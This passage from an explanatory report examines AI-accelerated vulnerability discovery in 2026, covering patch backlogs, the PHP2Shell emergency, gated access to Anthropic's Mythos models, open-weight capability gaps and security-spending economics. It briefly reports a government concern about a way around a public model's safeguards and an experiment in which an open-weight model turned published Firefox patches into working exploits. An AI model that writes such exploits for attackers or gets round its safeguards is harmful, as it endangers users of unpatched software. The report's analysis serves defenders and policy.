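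The request makes sense for an overworked maintainer, but it leaves users exposed for longer. Outside checks also take time. Garrity found 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. If other people can find the same flaws while a report waits, attackers can too. Sending unchecked reports avoids the wait but leaves maintainers to do the checking.

Pesoli and colleagues want organisations that depend on open-source programs to pay for the checking as well as the searches, and to prepare the patches. Suppose $700 of each $1,000 repair is for preparing the patch and $300 is for the maintainers' review. If the sender did everything except the review, the volunteers' share of the work in the example would fall from $200,000 to $30,000.

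Reviewing patches is harder to delegate. A security patch can change how other parts of a program behave, and Pesoli and colleagues point out that a maintainer who can review one such patch by hand may struggle to understand a hundred. They suggest measuring these programmes by accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, which Anthropic's dashboard doesn't report.

As in Anderson's example, defenders do better when they can remove a whole class of bugs at once. Outside researchers had repeatedly used the same kind of attack to escape one of Firefox's protective layers, so Mozilla changed the browser's design instead of fixing each case. Mozilla later saw in its records that the AI agents had tried that attack many times and failed. But a change like this requires someone who understands the whole program, and volunteers who are busy answering reports have less time for it.

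### How soon the attackers arrive

Slow repairs do less harm if attackers are also slow to exploit flaws. Surnow writes that the time between a flaw's public disclosure and its "weaponization" fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. He does not say which flaws these figures cover, or whether "weaponization" means a working exploit or an actual attack.

Pesoli and colleagues cite VulnCheck's count of more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws from 2025, but only about 1% of that year's flaws had led to confirmed attacks by the end of 2025. Some of the exploits were AI-written code that made it harder for defenders to judge which flaws were dangerous. The average time to exploitation of 1.5 days also leaves out every flaw that nobody has exploited, so it can't describe a typical newly announced flaw.

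Comparing 2018 with 2026 may also be misleading. If the years refer to when the flaws became public, attackers have had eight years to start exploiting a flaw from 2018, but less than a year for one from 2026. Suppose that attackers never get faster, and that they always exploit half of each year's chosen flaws after one day and the other half after three years. In 2026, the average delay would be about a year and a half for the 2018 flaws and one day for the 2026 flaws, because the slow half of the 2026 attacks wouldn't have happened yet.

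Attackers have probably become faster. A patch shows anyone who studies it where the flaw was, and AI makes studying it faster, as in the eight-hour Chrome session that Crosley described. But a drop from years to days is too large to accept without knowing how it was measured.

A better figure for defenders comes from VulnCheck, which counted 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day each appeared in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A company that waited for the catalogue entry could not have patched roughly 256 of the flaws before attacks began, however quickly it acted. It had at least some time to patch the other 628.

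Many companies use up that time. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches covered flaws in internet-facing equipment, such as the devices that let staff connect from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year, and took a median of 32 days to do so. A company that takes 32 days is exposed for about three weeks or more whether attackers need one day or ten, so their speed makes fairly little difference. Tarn Cycles, with its six-week delay, is exposed for even longer.

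When software makers fix flaws faster, they can add to this delay. In May, Anthropic noted that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. One update can contain many fixes, so a customer doesn't necessarily have five times as much work. Firefox users, for example, got 271 fixes by installing a single new version. Installing updates is harder for a company that has to test each one against its own software or stop a factory to install it.

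### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP strained all of these stages at once. PHP is a programming language used across much of the web, including in the publishing system WordPress and the web shop software Magento. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, reported that nearly 70% of websites needed an update and that an attacker could use the flaws to take full control of a server.

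The two flaws had been in PHP for decades. Researchers at the security company Wiz said that showing how to exploit them took a chain of steps that people could barely manage, and that AI had made this substantially easier. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the firm Calif found one of the flaws with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz found both independently. Because two teams found the same flaw, there is some evidence that defenders and attackers with similar models will find the same flaws. It also means the flaw was unlikely to stay secret for long.

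PHP's maintainers, OpenAI, Wiz and others spent two months preparing fixes and protections. On the evening of Tuesday 20 October, the maintainers warned users to get ready for an urgent update, which they released the next day. Word had leaked by then. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that its decoy servers, set up to attract and record attacks, received the first apparent attempt to exploit the flaw about 16 hours before the patch. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patch.

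Website owners who heard about the flaws before the patch was released could either leave their sites running and risk an attack or shut them down. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reports that dozens of government agencies issued warnings overnight. Wikipedia and the Internet Archive were among the sites affected, according to TechRadar's *PHP security crisis*, and banks in Japan went offline. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of websites, started filtering out suspected attacks at 3:02 UTC, hours before the patch, and so protected customers who hadn't yet done anything themselves.

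The feared wave of break-ins did not follow at first. On the day of the release, experts told Krebs that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. A day later, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. AI had helped to find the flaws, but the security company watchTowr saw attackers try a variety of AI-written exploits without success.

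SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that by 26 October a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 break-ins on decoy servers set up to make the attack easy. There were still no public reports of a successful attack on a real organisation. Palo Alto Networks had linked a break-in at a European government agency to PHP, then withdrew the statement because it couldn't confirm how the attackers got in.

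In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security world had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins isn't enough to tell. The flaws were hard to exploit, but many sites were also patched, filtered or offline during the most dangerous days, and nobody knows how many would have been broken into otherwise. Some victims may not have noticed, since an attacker can leave a hidden way back into a server and use it months later.

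The difficulty of the attack may not protect the remaining sites for long. SC Media UK also reports that the security firm Trail of Bits has built an unreleased exploit, which its chief executive says works reliably against ordinary servers. If so, a criminal group with a good enough model could eventually build one too.

*AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI has since published for handling serious flaws found by AI. Under the plan, which is based on the PHP case, a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Telling the big hosting and filtering companies early lets them protect millions of sites before the patch is public, but anyone who learns of the flaw might leak it.

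No plan of this kind installs the patch on Tarn's server. If Tarn's administrator works only Mondays and Tuesdays, they would have gone home just before the warning came out on Tuesday evening and returned on Monday, 26 October. That day, one laboratory's decoys recorded more than 5,100 attempts in an hour, the most since the emergency began. The administrator would also have had updates other than PHP to install, since Krebs reported that Microsoft had patched more than 1,400 flaws that month.

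Tarn might not have been able to install the patch. The PHP project no longer updates version 8.1 or anything older, and Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions. A shop using one of these versions would have to move to a newer one, and its software might not work with the newer PHP until the software's maker had adapted it.

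## Who gains when access to the strongest models is restricted?

The people who found the PHP flaws had about two months to prepare fixes before word leaked. AI companies have tried to give defenders a similar advantage on a larger scale by letting vetted organisations use a strong model before others. This helps the chosen organisations and, through their patches, everyone who uses their software, but other defenders have to wait for access.

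### From 50 organisations to an application form

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 organisations. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic feared its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, would make large-scale AI-driven attacks more likely that year.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The maker of Tarn's web shop software, with its 500 customers, would have been far too small to join. Anthropic declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't judge its choices. Anthropic also wrote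 that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, which is about a thousand times as many as it had given access.

A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders. Anthropic says the two are the same underlying model, with safeguards lifted in some areas for Mythos 5. From then on, the public could use the model but not most of its hacking ability.

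### The June restrictions

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either new model. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't easily tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched off both models for every customer, according to S&P Global.

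Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it allowed a list of organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security risks, DW reports. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July.

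Surnow objects that the government never clearly explained its reasons or criteria, which makes it hard for companies to rely on these models. Acting fast has some merit when a safeguard on a public model may have failed, but the vetted users of Mythos 5 had no safeguard to bypass, and cutting them off did not repair Fable 5.

The effects lasted longer abroad. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations". Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, was also open only to some American organisations until October, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's rules.

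### The rules in December 2026

In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into the larger Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its public models block most security work, and each higher level removes more of those blocks but requires stricter checks.

PyTorchKR says the lowest level, Defense Access, covers work such as monitoring networks and analysing malware, and individual researchers can apply. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access, which covers testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. Participants must let Anthropic keep records of their use, and Defense Access users have until 15 December to switch to phishing-resistant logins. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer monitoring in exchange for fewer filters.

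The newest version, Mythos 5.2, costs $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of Mythos Preview's $125, so price is a smaller obstacle than it was in the spring.

By June, OpenAI had a similar system that gave unrestricted access only to vetted security researchers and to government and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Google released Gemini 4 Argon to its partners on 30 September and to everyone else on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. That two-week head start gave partners enough time to start looking for flaws but not to fix many of them.

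### How long the head start lasts

Defenders' head start ends when attackers get a comparable model. Open-weight models are the main concern, because their makers can't withdraw them once people have copied them. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. For *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) used an index that combines the results of several cybersecurity tests into one score. They took the highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and checked when the best closed models had reached about the same score.

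| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | best closed models in October 2026 | 171 |

GLM-5.3 falls between the best models of March and April, which were six to seven months old by mid-October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

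The two estimates are closer than they look. AISI counted the months between one model's release and another's, while Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by AISI's method it was only four or five months behind. Epoch's figure grows every month until a better open-weight model appears, and one may already have appeared. According to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), early results suggested that Kimi K3.1 Pro, due in November, might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work.

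In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Less than four months later, on 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". This slightly overstates GLM-5.3's capabilities, since it scores below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

By the end of August, the first 50 organisations had been using Mythos Preview for about five months, and the next 150 for three months at most. Researchers who applied under the October rules had no head start over GLM-5.3, but they could get a stronger model than the one attackers could download.

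### Getting the fixes to users

A head start protects a company from a particular flaw only if

time to find the flaw + time to repair it + time to install the patch < head start

Suppose the head start is 150 days. The maker of Tarn's web shop software takes 30 days to find a flaw and 60 to repair it, and Tarn takes its usual 42 days to install the patch. Tarn is therefore patched after 132 days, 18 days before the head start ends. If the maker gets access to the model 60 days later, Tarn is patched 42 days too late. Many repairs take much longer than 60 days, as Glasswing's backlog of unpatched reports shows.

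Even this calculation is too optimistic, because attackers who can study a published patch may need only a weaker model to exploit the flaw. Ament and colleagues tested this on six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Mozilla adds patches to Firefox's public code before users receive them. In that interval, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions, each in under two days for about $1,000.

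The team had spent more than $100,000, partly on building a realistic test environment, so an attacker's first success could cost far more than $1,000. A similar sum spent on Chrome produced no working attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, which shortens the interval but doesn't eliminate it.

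Tarn's 42-day wait to install a patch would therefore be dangerous even if attackers never got a model as good as Mythos. Early access gives software makers more time to find and fix flaws but gives their customers hardly any more time to install the fixes. In October Anthropic (2026) admitted that despite the many flaws Glasswing's partners had found, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

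### Who has to wait

Uren (2026) was premature in arguing in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over restricting Mythos moot. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By the end of September, Uren's argument was stronger. A few months' delay still has some value, but restricting access also harms the defenders who are left out.

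Surnow forecasts heavy losses for small and foreign firms, partly because of who gets access to the strongest models. Criminals can get more money from large companies, but these companies can also afford the best security and are more likely to get the best models. Gangs seeking big payouts may therefore target large companies abroad, while small firms suffer most inside the United States. Surnow adds that small firms may lack the money and staff to use a strong model even if they are allowed to. If so, security could become another barrier to entering a market, and large companies would gain customers as well as protection.

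There are no figures yet comparing losses among those with and without access. Part of the forecast is out of date because, under the October rules, small firms and individual researchers can now apply for access. The rest of the forecast has some support from Mosk's study, in which outside researchers reported more flaws in the code of companies without early access.

Surnow reports that prominent independent researchers found the safeguards on public models so strict that the models were nearly useless to them. Defense Access should help, but someone who works alone testing clients' systems still can't get Red Team Access. Anthropic presumably finds it easier to check an organisation than a single person, and a criminal could pose as an independent tester. But independent testers may be the only ones a small company can afford.

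Restricting access to the strongest models may make little difference to some companies. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, Sanabria (2026) offers his best guess that criminals who attack the easiest targets don't need new flaws, because they still earn enough from flaws that are years old. If he is right, a company that hasn't installed patches since 2023 would gain little from keeping Mythos away from criminals or from getting access to it.

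### Organisations that better tools don't reach

In August 2025, before Mythos existed, Murphy and Stone described such companies as "trailing-edge organizations", meaning ones that depend on old software, have few security staff and are slow to install patches. These organisations are common. In a British government survey, 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password.

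A shortage of capable attackers protected these organisations. Murphy and Stone attribute the shortage to two causes. Legitimate software jobs pay well for the same skills, and some people who could have attacked feared arrest. Investigators often identify attackers by the tools they reuse and the hours they work, and an AI agent that writes new tools and works around the clock leaves fewer of these clues.

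Neglecting security could make financial sense when the risk of an attack is low. Suppose spending $20,000 a year would halve a company's risk of a $500,000 loss. If the risk is 2% a year, the spending prevents an average of $5,000 in losses and isn't worth it. If cheaper attacks raise the risk to 20%, the same spending prevents an average of $50,000 and is worth it.

Murphy and Stone argue that companies shouldn't wait until the risk rises to spend money on security, because many others would then be hiring from the same small pool of experts, and because repairs are slow even with money available. Equifax, an American credit agency, had a security chief and an IT department, but years after an internal audit found eight deficiencies in how it installed patches, it still hadn't put the audit's recommendations into effect. In 2017 it missed one old server when installing an urgent patch,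 and attackers used that server to steal the records of about 148 million people.

An attacked company's own losses are only part of the damage. The 2017 WannaCry attack spread to hundreds of thousands of computers through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. It caused more than $4 billion in losses, while the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. A company deciding whether to install a patch has little reason to consider the harm to its customers or to the next company infected.

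AI tools could help with some of this. A program that keeps a list of every machine would probably have found Equifax's forgotten server. But each company's network is different, so somebody has to connect the program to it, pay for it to run continuously and act on what it finds. Companies without security staff have nobody to do that, so they benefit more easily when a supplier uses AI to improve its own product and sends out the improved version.

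Some of the 2025 argument is now out of date. Murphy and Stone wrote that making fixes was not what held most defenders back, but it clearly does hold back the volunteers who now receive AI-written reports. They also said models struggled to rewrite old code, but Anthropic now lists rebuilding old programs in safer programming languages among the uses for Mythos. A company would still have to test the rebuilt program and switch over to it.

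Murphy and Stone advise companies to start by giving one senior person the authority to order security changes. They also recommend that companies list every system, measure how long patches take to install, check suppliers' security records before buying, and use AI to review any software they write. Tarn could do most of this in a few days, because it has few systems and an owner who can simply decide. Larger organisations with old systems would find it harder, as Equifax did.

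### Shared services and safer defaults

Surnow proposes "security-as-a-service", in which an AI company or a trusted third party scans a customer's systems without giving the customer the model. According to *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026), Anthropic began offering such scans to company security teams in August, using Mythos 5 with mandatory human review. Since October it has also offered free scans to open-source projects and sent engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure. Murphy and Stone would go further and have governments provide or subsidise audits for small companies.

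Audits need people as well as models. If each audit takes three days, one auditor working 220 days a year can visit about 73 companies, so a country with a million small companies would need roughly 13,600 auditors to reach them all every year. AI could shorten the visits, but fixing the problems they find is the bigger difficulty. A scan might find forty problems, and Tarn's administrator would have only two days a week to fix them. A service that also made the repairs would solve this, but it would need permission to change its customers' systems, and anyone who broke into the service could then reach all of them. Criminals already look for suppliers with this kind of access, as they showed when they stole from about 200 customers of one software provider.

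Suppliers can spare customers much of this work by making products that are safe by default. Surnow wants companies to build security in from the start instead of relying on later patches. If the supplier hosted and updated Tarn's web shop, Tarn would no longer wait six weeks for patches. Storage that stays private unless somebody deliberately opens it would have prevented the open folder, and compulsory two-factor authentication would make the bookkeeper's reused password much less useful to a thief.

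Surnow concedes that this would slow development and raise costs. The more serious problem is that safer new products don't protect anyone who keeps using the old ones. When Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, was discovered in 2014, a simple fix was available quickly. But owners of the many devices that contained the software had to wait weeks for the device makers to release updates. Some makers had gone out of business, so their customers never got an update. A company running an outdated version of PHP is in much the same position today.

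### Liability

Companies have little reason to pay for security that mainly protects other people unless they can be made to pay for the harm. Murphy and Stone propose letting people sue a company that lost their data if it failed to follow reasonable practices, with a minimum standard set by law. The Equifax breach shows the promise and limits of holding companies liable. Surnow puts the company's legal settlements at $575 million to $700 million, and a court also ordered it to spend at least $1 billion on security. The settlements came to only about $4 to $5 for each person whose records were stolen.

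Small companies are harder to influence through lawsuits. If Tarn lost the records of 50,000 customers and owed each of them $100, the bill would be $5 million. Tarn would probably go bankrupt long before paying it, so a larger penalty would neither compensate the customers nor deter the owner much more. Murphy and Stone accept that lawsuits may not change how small organisations behave, and that some may not know about the risk.

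Surnow also argues that it is unfair to punish a company that took reasonable care when the fault lay in software it had bought, and suggests treating software makers more like car makers. American law doesn't clearly treat them this way. SolarWinds, for example, was not held liable for the 2020 attack that spread through its software. Whether AI companies are liable for attacks carried out with their models is also unsettled.

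Making suppliers liable would put the cost on the people best able to remove a flaw, and one supplier's improvements would protect all of its customers. But commercial products often include code that volunteers give away, and those volunteers might stop publishing if they were liable for damages they couldn't pay. A law could instead hold the company selling the product responsible for everything in it, including the free code. That company would then have a reason to pay for checking and repairing the volunteers' code, though a small supplier might stop selling the product and leave its existing customers without updates.

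## Should organisations protect their most valuable assets first?

If attacks multiply and the security budget stays the same, a company has to leave some systems less protected than it would like. Durbin, in *A practical playbook for securing mission-critical information*, recommends first protecting the "crown jewels", the few information assets whose loss would seriously damage the business. Durbin heads the Information Security Forum, which advises companies on security. At Tarn Cycles, the crown jewels would be the customer records, and the web shop and the bookkeeper's machine would come after them.

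The argument for protecting the most valuable assets first is that each dollar should go where it prevents the most loss. Where that is depends not only on an asset's value but also on how likely an attack is, how much a security measure would help, what the measure costs, and what else an attacker could reach from that asset.

### How much protection is worth buying

The standard model of how much to spend comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. It considers one set of information, such as a customer list, and uses four quantities:

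- *t*, the chance that somebody attacks it
- *λ*, what the company loses if the attack succeeds
- *v*, the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more on security
- *z*, the extra spending

Spending *z* lowers the attacker's chance of success from *v* to a smaller number, *S*. The company's net benefit is then

net benefit = (*v* − *S*) × *t* × *λ* − *z*

Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar spent helps less than the one before. The company should stop when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss. That point depends on how quickly spending reduces the risk, which they modelled with two broad families of formulas. In both, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e*, about 37%, of the expected loss without the extra spending (*v* × *t* × *λ*).

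One of the simplest formulas is *S* = *v* ÷ (*αz* + 1), where *α* measures how much protection a dollar buys. Suppose a breach would cost $4 million, the chance of an attack in a year is 10%, and half of attacks would succeed. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If *α* is 0.00001, so that spending $100,000 would halve the attacker's chance of success, the best amount is

*z* = (√(*α* × *v* × *t* × *λ*) − 1) ÷ *α* = (√2 − 1) ÷ 0.00001 ≈ $41,400

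This is about 21% of the expected loss.

If cheaper attacks raise the chance of an attack from 10% to 40%, the expected loss rises to $800,000 and the best amount to spend on security rises to about $182,800, more than four times as much as before. A company that kept spending $41,400 would face a total yearly cost, including security and expected losses, of about $607,000, compared with $466,000 if it spent the new best amount. In this model, a company should respond to more attacks by increasing its security budget, and it needs to narrow its protection only if it can't.

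Gordon and Loeb also found that protecting the most vulnerable information isn't always the best use of money. In their second family of formulas, protecting highly vulnerable information is so expensive that a company may do better to spend nothing on it. With the same *α* and the original 10% chance of an attack, extra protection is worth buying only when *v* is between roughly 10% and 70%. One of their examples is a firm's plan to sell part of its business. So many people may know about the plan that keeping it secret would cost more than the secrecy is worth.

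### What the 37% rule leaves out

Active Cyber (2026) describes 37% as a widely used benchmark for security spending. The percentage applies to the expected loss, not to the asset's value. In the first example above, 37% of the expected loss is $74,000 a year, whereas 37% of the $4 million at stake would be nearly $1.5 million.

The figure isn't a universal ceiling either. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* gives cases that satisfy all of the model's original conditions but call for spending up to half of the expected loss. Without one technical condition, the best amount can approach the whole expected loss, which can happen when a company can remove a risk completely. If $90,000 would eliminate an expected loss of $100,000, and each dollar bought an equal share of that protection, the company should spend the full $90,000.

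Other assumptions matter more for AI-driven attacks. The model covers a single period and a single kind of threat. It assumes the company cares only about its average loss, which is unrealistic for a company that one breach could bankrupt. It also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, so better security never leads a criminal to choose another target. Finally, it assumes the company can buy security in small amounts and already has some in place.

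Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that their model doesn't cover cases where one investment protects several sets of information with related risks. This is a serious gap for a company deciding what to protect first, because an attacker who gets into one system can often reach others.

### A database and a website

Suppose a company has a database whose breach would cost it $5 million, and there is a 10% chance each year that somebody breaches it directly. It also has a website whose breach would cost $50,000, and the yearly chance of that is 40%. A measure costing $30,000 a year could halve the risk of a direct attack on either.

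The measure would prevent an average loss of $250,000 a year for the database (5% of $5 million), but only $10,000 for the website (20% of $50,000), which is less than the measure costs. The company should therefore use it only for the database.

Suppose that one in ten break-ins at the website lets the attacker continue to the database. Website break-ins then add a 4% yearly chance of a database breach, ignoring years in which both kinds of attack succeed. Halving the website's risk now prevents $110,000 of damage, $10,000 to the website and $100,000 to the database. Spending $30,000 to protect the website is therefore well worthwhile, even though the website itself is worth no more than before.

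The company could also separate the two systems so that nobody can get from one to the other. If this also costs $30,000 a year, the choices are:

| Measure | Loss prevented if the systems aren't connected | Loss prevented if they are |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the database from direct attack | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Protect the website | $10,000 | $110,000 |
| Cut the path between them | $0 | $200,000 |

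With $60,000 to spend, the company should protect the database and cut the path. Once the path is cut, protecting the website would again prevent only $10,000 in losses, and ranking the assets by value would give the right answer.

Ranking assets by their own value is therefore misleading unless the company has cut the paths between them. Even a path that few attackers get through can matter. Protecting the website pays for itself once the website adds a 0.8% yearly chance of attackers reaching the database, which means that one website break-in in 50 leads to the database. If separating the two systems stopped only 80% of the attackers who would otherwise have got through, that 0.8% chance would remain.

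AI could make these paths more dangerous, because agents are getting better at moving through networks. If agents raised the chance of getting from the website to the database from one in ten to one in two, protecting the website would prevent $510,000 in losses a year, about twice as much as protecting the database directly. The website would then belong first on the list, even though the database is worth 100 times as much.

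Ranking assets one at a time also undervalues measures that protect many of them. Suppose the company has 40 minor machines, each with a 0.5% yearly chance of letting an attacker into the database. Spending $30,000 to halve the risk from one machine would prevent only about $12,500 in expected losses a year. But together, the machines give an attacker about an 18% yearly chance of getting in. A system that installed updates on all 40 and halved the risk from each would prevent about $430,000 in expected losses a year, so it would be well worth $100,000.

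Real breaches have followed such paths. The hackers who reached Uber's customer data started with employees' reused passwords, and those who stole Equifax's records got in through one forgotten server. At Tarn, changing the password that gives access from the web shop to the bookkeeper's machine would take almost no effort and would help protect the customer records, even though nobody would list that password among Tarn's most valuable assets.

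To use this approach, a company has to know what systems it has and how they connect. Its probability estimates will also be rough, but it often doesn't need exact ones. In the example, protecting the website is worthwhile whether one break-in in ten or one in thirty reaches the database.

### Are companies protecting less?

People who argue for narrowing protection assume that budgets aren't keeping up with attacks. The research firm IANS interviewed 500 American security executives for its 2026 budget survey. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that median budget growth was zero and that 55% of the executives had kept their budgets flat or cut them. *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending* (Jones, 2026) reports that average spending still rose 5%, compared with 4% the year before. The average can rise while the median stays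 flat if a minority of companies increase their spending substantially. Among venture-backed companies, 71% had increased their budgets, most often by over 10%.

Other surveys found more growth. The consultancy BCG reports that over 80% of about 300 security leaders worldwide were continuing to increase their budgets into 2027. In a ManpowerGroup survey covered by WisBusiness' *Survey finds cybersecurity investments on the rise amid AI growth* (2026), 78% of technology leaders said they were raising cybersecurity spending. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports that security spending rose from 0.57% to 0.75% of revenue during 2025 in an annual benchmark of large organisations. The surveys covered different kinds of companies and different periods, which may explain much of the disagreement.

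Bigger budgets may still not be enough. According to BCG, security teams now have to protect their companies' own AI systems and evaluate many new security products on top of their previous work. In IANS's *2025 Security Budget Benchmark Report* (2025), nearly all security chiefs said their teams were short of staff, and that this had delayed or cancelled security projects. Cancelling a project narrows a company's protection, but not necessarily sensibly, because a staff shortage can stop an important project as easily as a minor one.

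The most direct evidence that security teams are deliberately narrowing their focus comes from an interview in *Bigger AI Security Budgets Should Be Coming In 2027* (Alspach, 2026). Gary Brickhouse, the security chief of GuidePoint Security, said many teams were spending their money on preventing the most catastrophic outcomes. He described their thinking as "I'm just trying to stop the really bad thing from happening." However, he was talking about making companies' own use of AI safe, not about defending them against AI-driven attacks, and he expected budgets to grow in 2027. GuidePoint also sells security services.

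Companies that are spending new money mostly spend it on tools that can cover a whole organisation. In the IANS survey, 69% of executives named AI as a priority for additional spending, 51% named automating security operations, and 39% named better control over who can log in to what. Holmes reports in *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets* that large companies plan to spend significantly more on monitoring how employees use AI and on AI models that detect vulnerabilities. Companies seem to be broadening their protection more than narrowing it to their most valuable assets, although a company could use a vulnerability scanner only on its database.

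Many organisations probably don't rank their assets at all. According to ICAEW's *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack confirms UK survey*, only about 30% of businesses and charities in DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, an official British survey, had carried out risk assessments. A company that has never assessed its risks may still protect its bank account more carefully than its website, but it probably hasn't worked out how an attacker could get from one to the other. The survey ran from August to December 2025, before the strongest models of 2026 came out, so companies may have changed their behaviour since then.

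Insurers could also influence what companies protect. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, says companies may find it harder to renew insurance if they can't show control over patching, exposed systems and incident response. These requirements apply to the whole company. Airmic doubted that Mythos alone would push up insurance prices generally. *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) similarly found that insurers were at first changing the wording of their policies rather than their prices.

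Insurance may not fully cover the assets a company leaves unprotected. *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026) reports that insurers have begun to exclude AI-related losses from some policies or cap what they pay for them. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports RAND's finding that most insurers' filings don't mention AI losses. The RAND study covered AI losses of every kind, so it doesn't show how insurers would treat an ordinary ransomware attack in which the criminals used AI.

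Nobody seems to have published figures on what share of security spending goes to companies' most valuable assets, or on how that share has changed. There is therefore very little evidence that companies are narrowing their protection to those assets, and their spending on company-wide tools suggests the opposite.

### What governments advise

Official advice is also broader than guarding a few assets. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned business leaders that AI would transform attack and defence within months rather than years. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) lists five practical actions:

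- Remove unnecessary access and connections to the outside, and isolate systems that don't need them.
- Install patches faster.
- Deal with old systems that their makers no longer support.
- Limit who can use critical systems, and require strong proof of identity.
- Prepare for break-ins before they happen.

The agencies say none of this is new. Several of the actions would cut the paths in the database example. Isolating the website would do so directly, and limiting access would make a stolen password less useful.

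When these governments do set priorities, they often rank systems by how exposed they are. Britain's NCSC warned in May of a coming "patch wave", a rush of updates for newly discovered flaws. It told organisations to secure the edge of their networks first and then work inwards, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. The NCSC said those that can't patch everything should start with external systems and critical security infrastructure. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) also starts with flaws in internet-facing systems. It tells companies to disconnect test systems from the internet if they can't restrict access to them, and to divide their networks to stop intruders spreading.

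Ranking systems by exposure has the opposite weakness to ranking them by value, because it ignores how much the company would lose in an attack. If the website in the example had no connection to the database, it would still be more exposed than the database, and the company would spend $30,000 to prevent a $10,000 loss. Exposure is a good guide when an attacker could use the system to reach something important, or when protecting it costs little. For example, switching off an unused test server costs almost nothing, so the company has little need to calculate the savings first.

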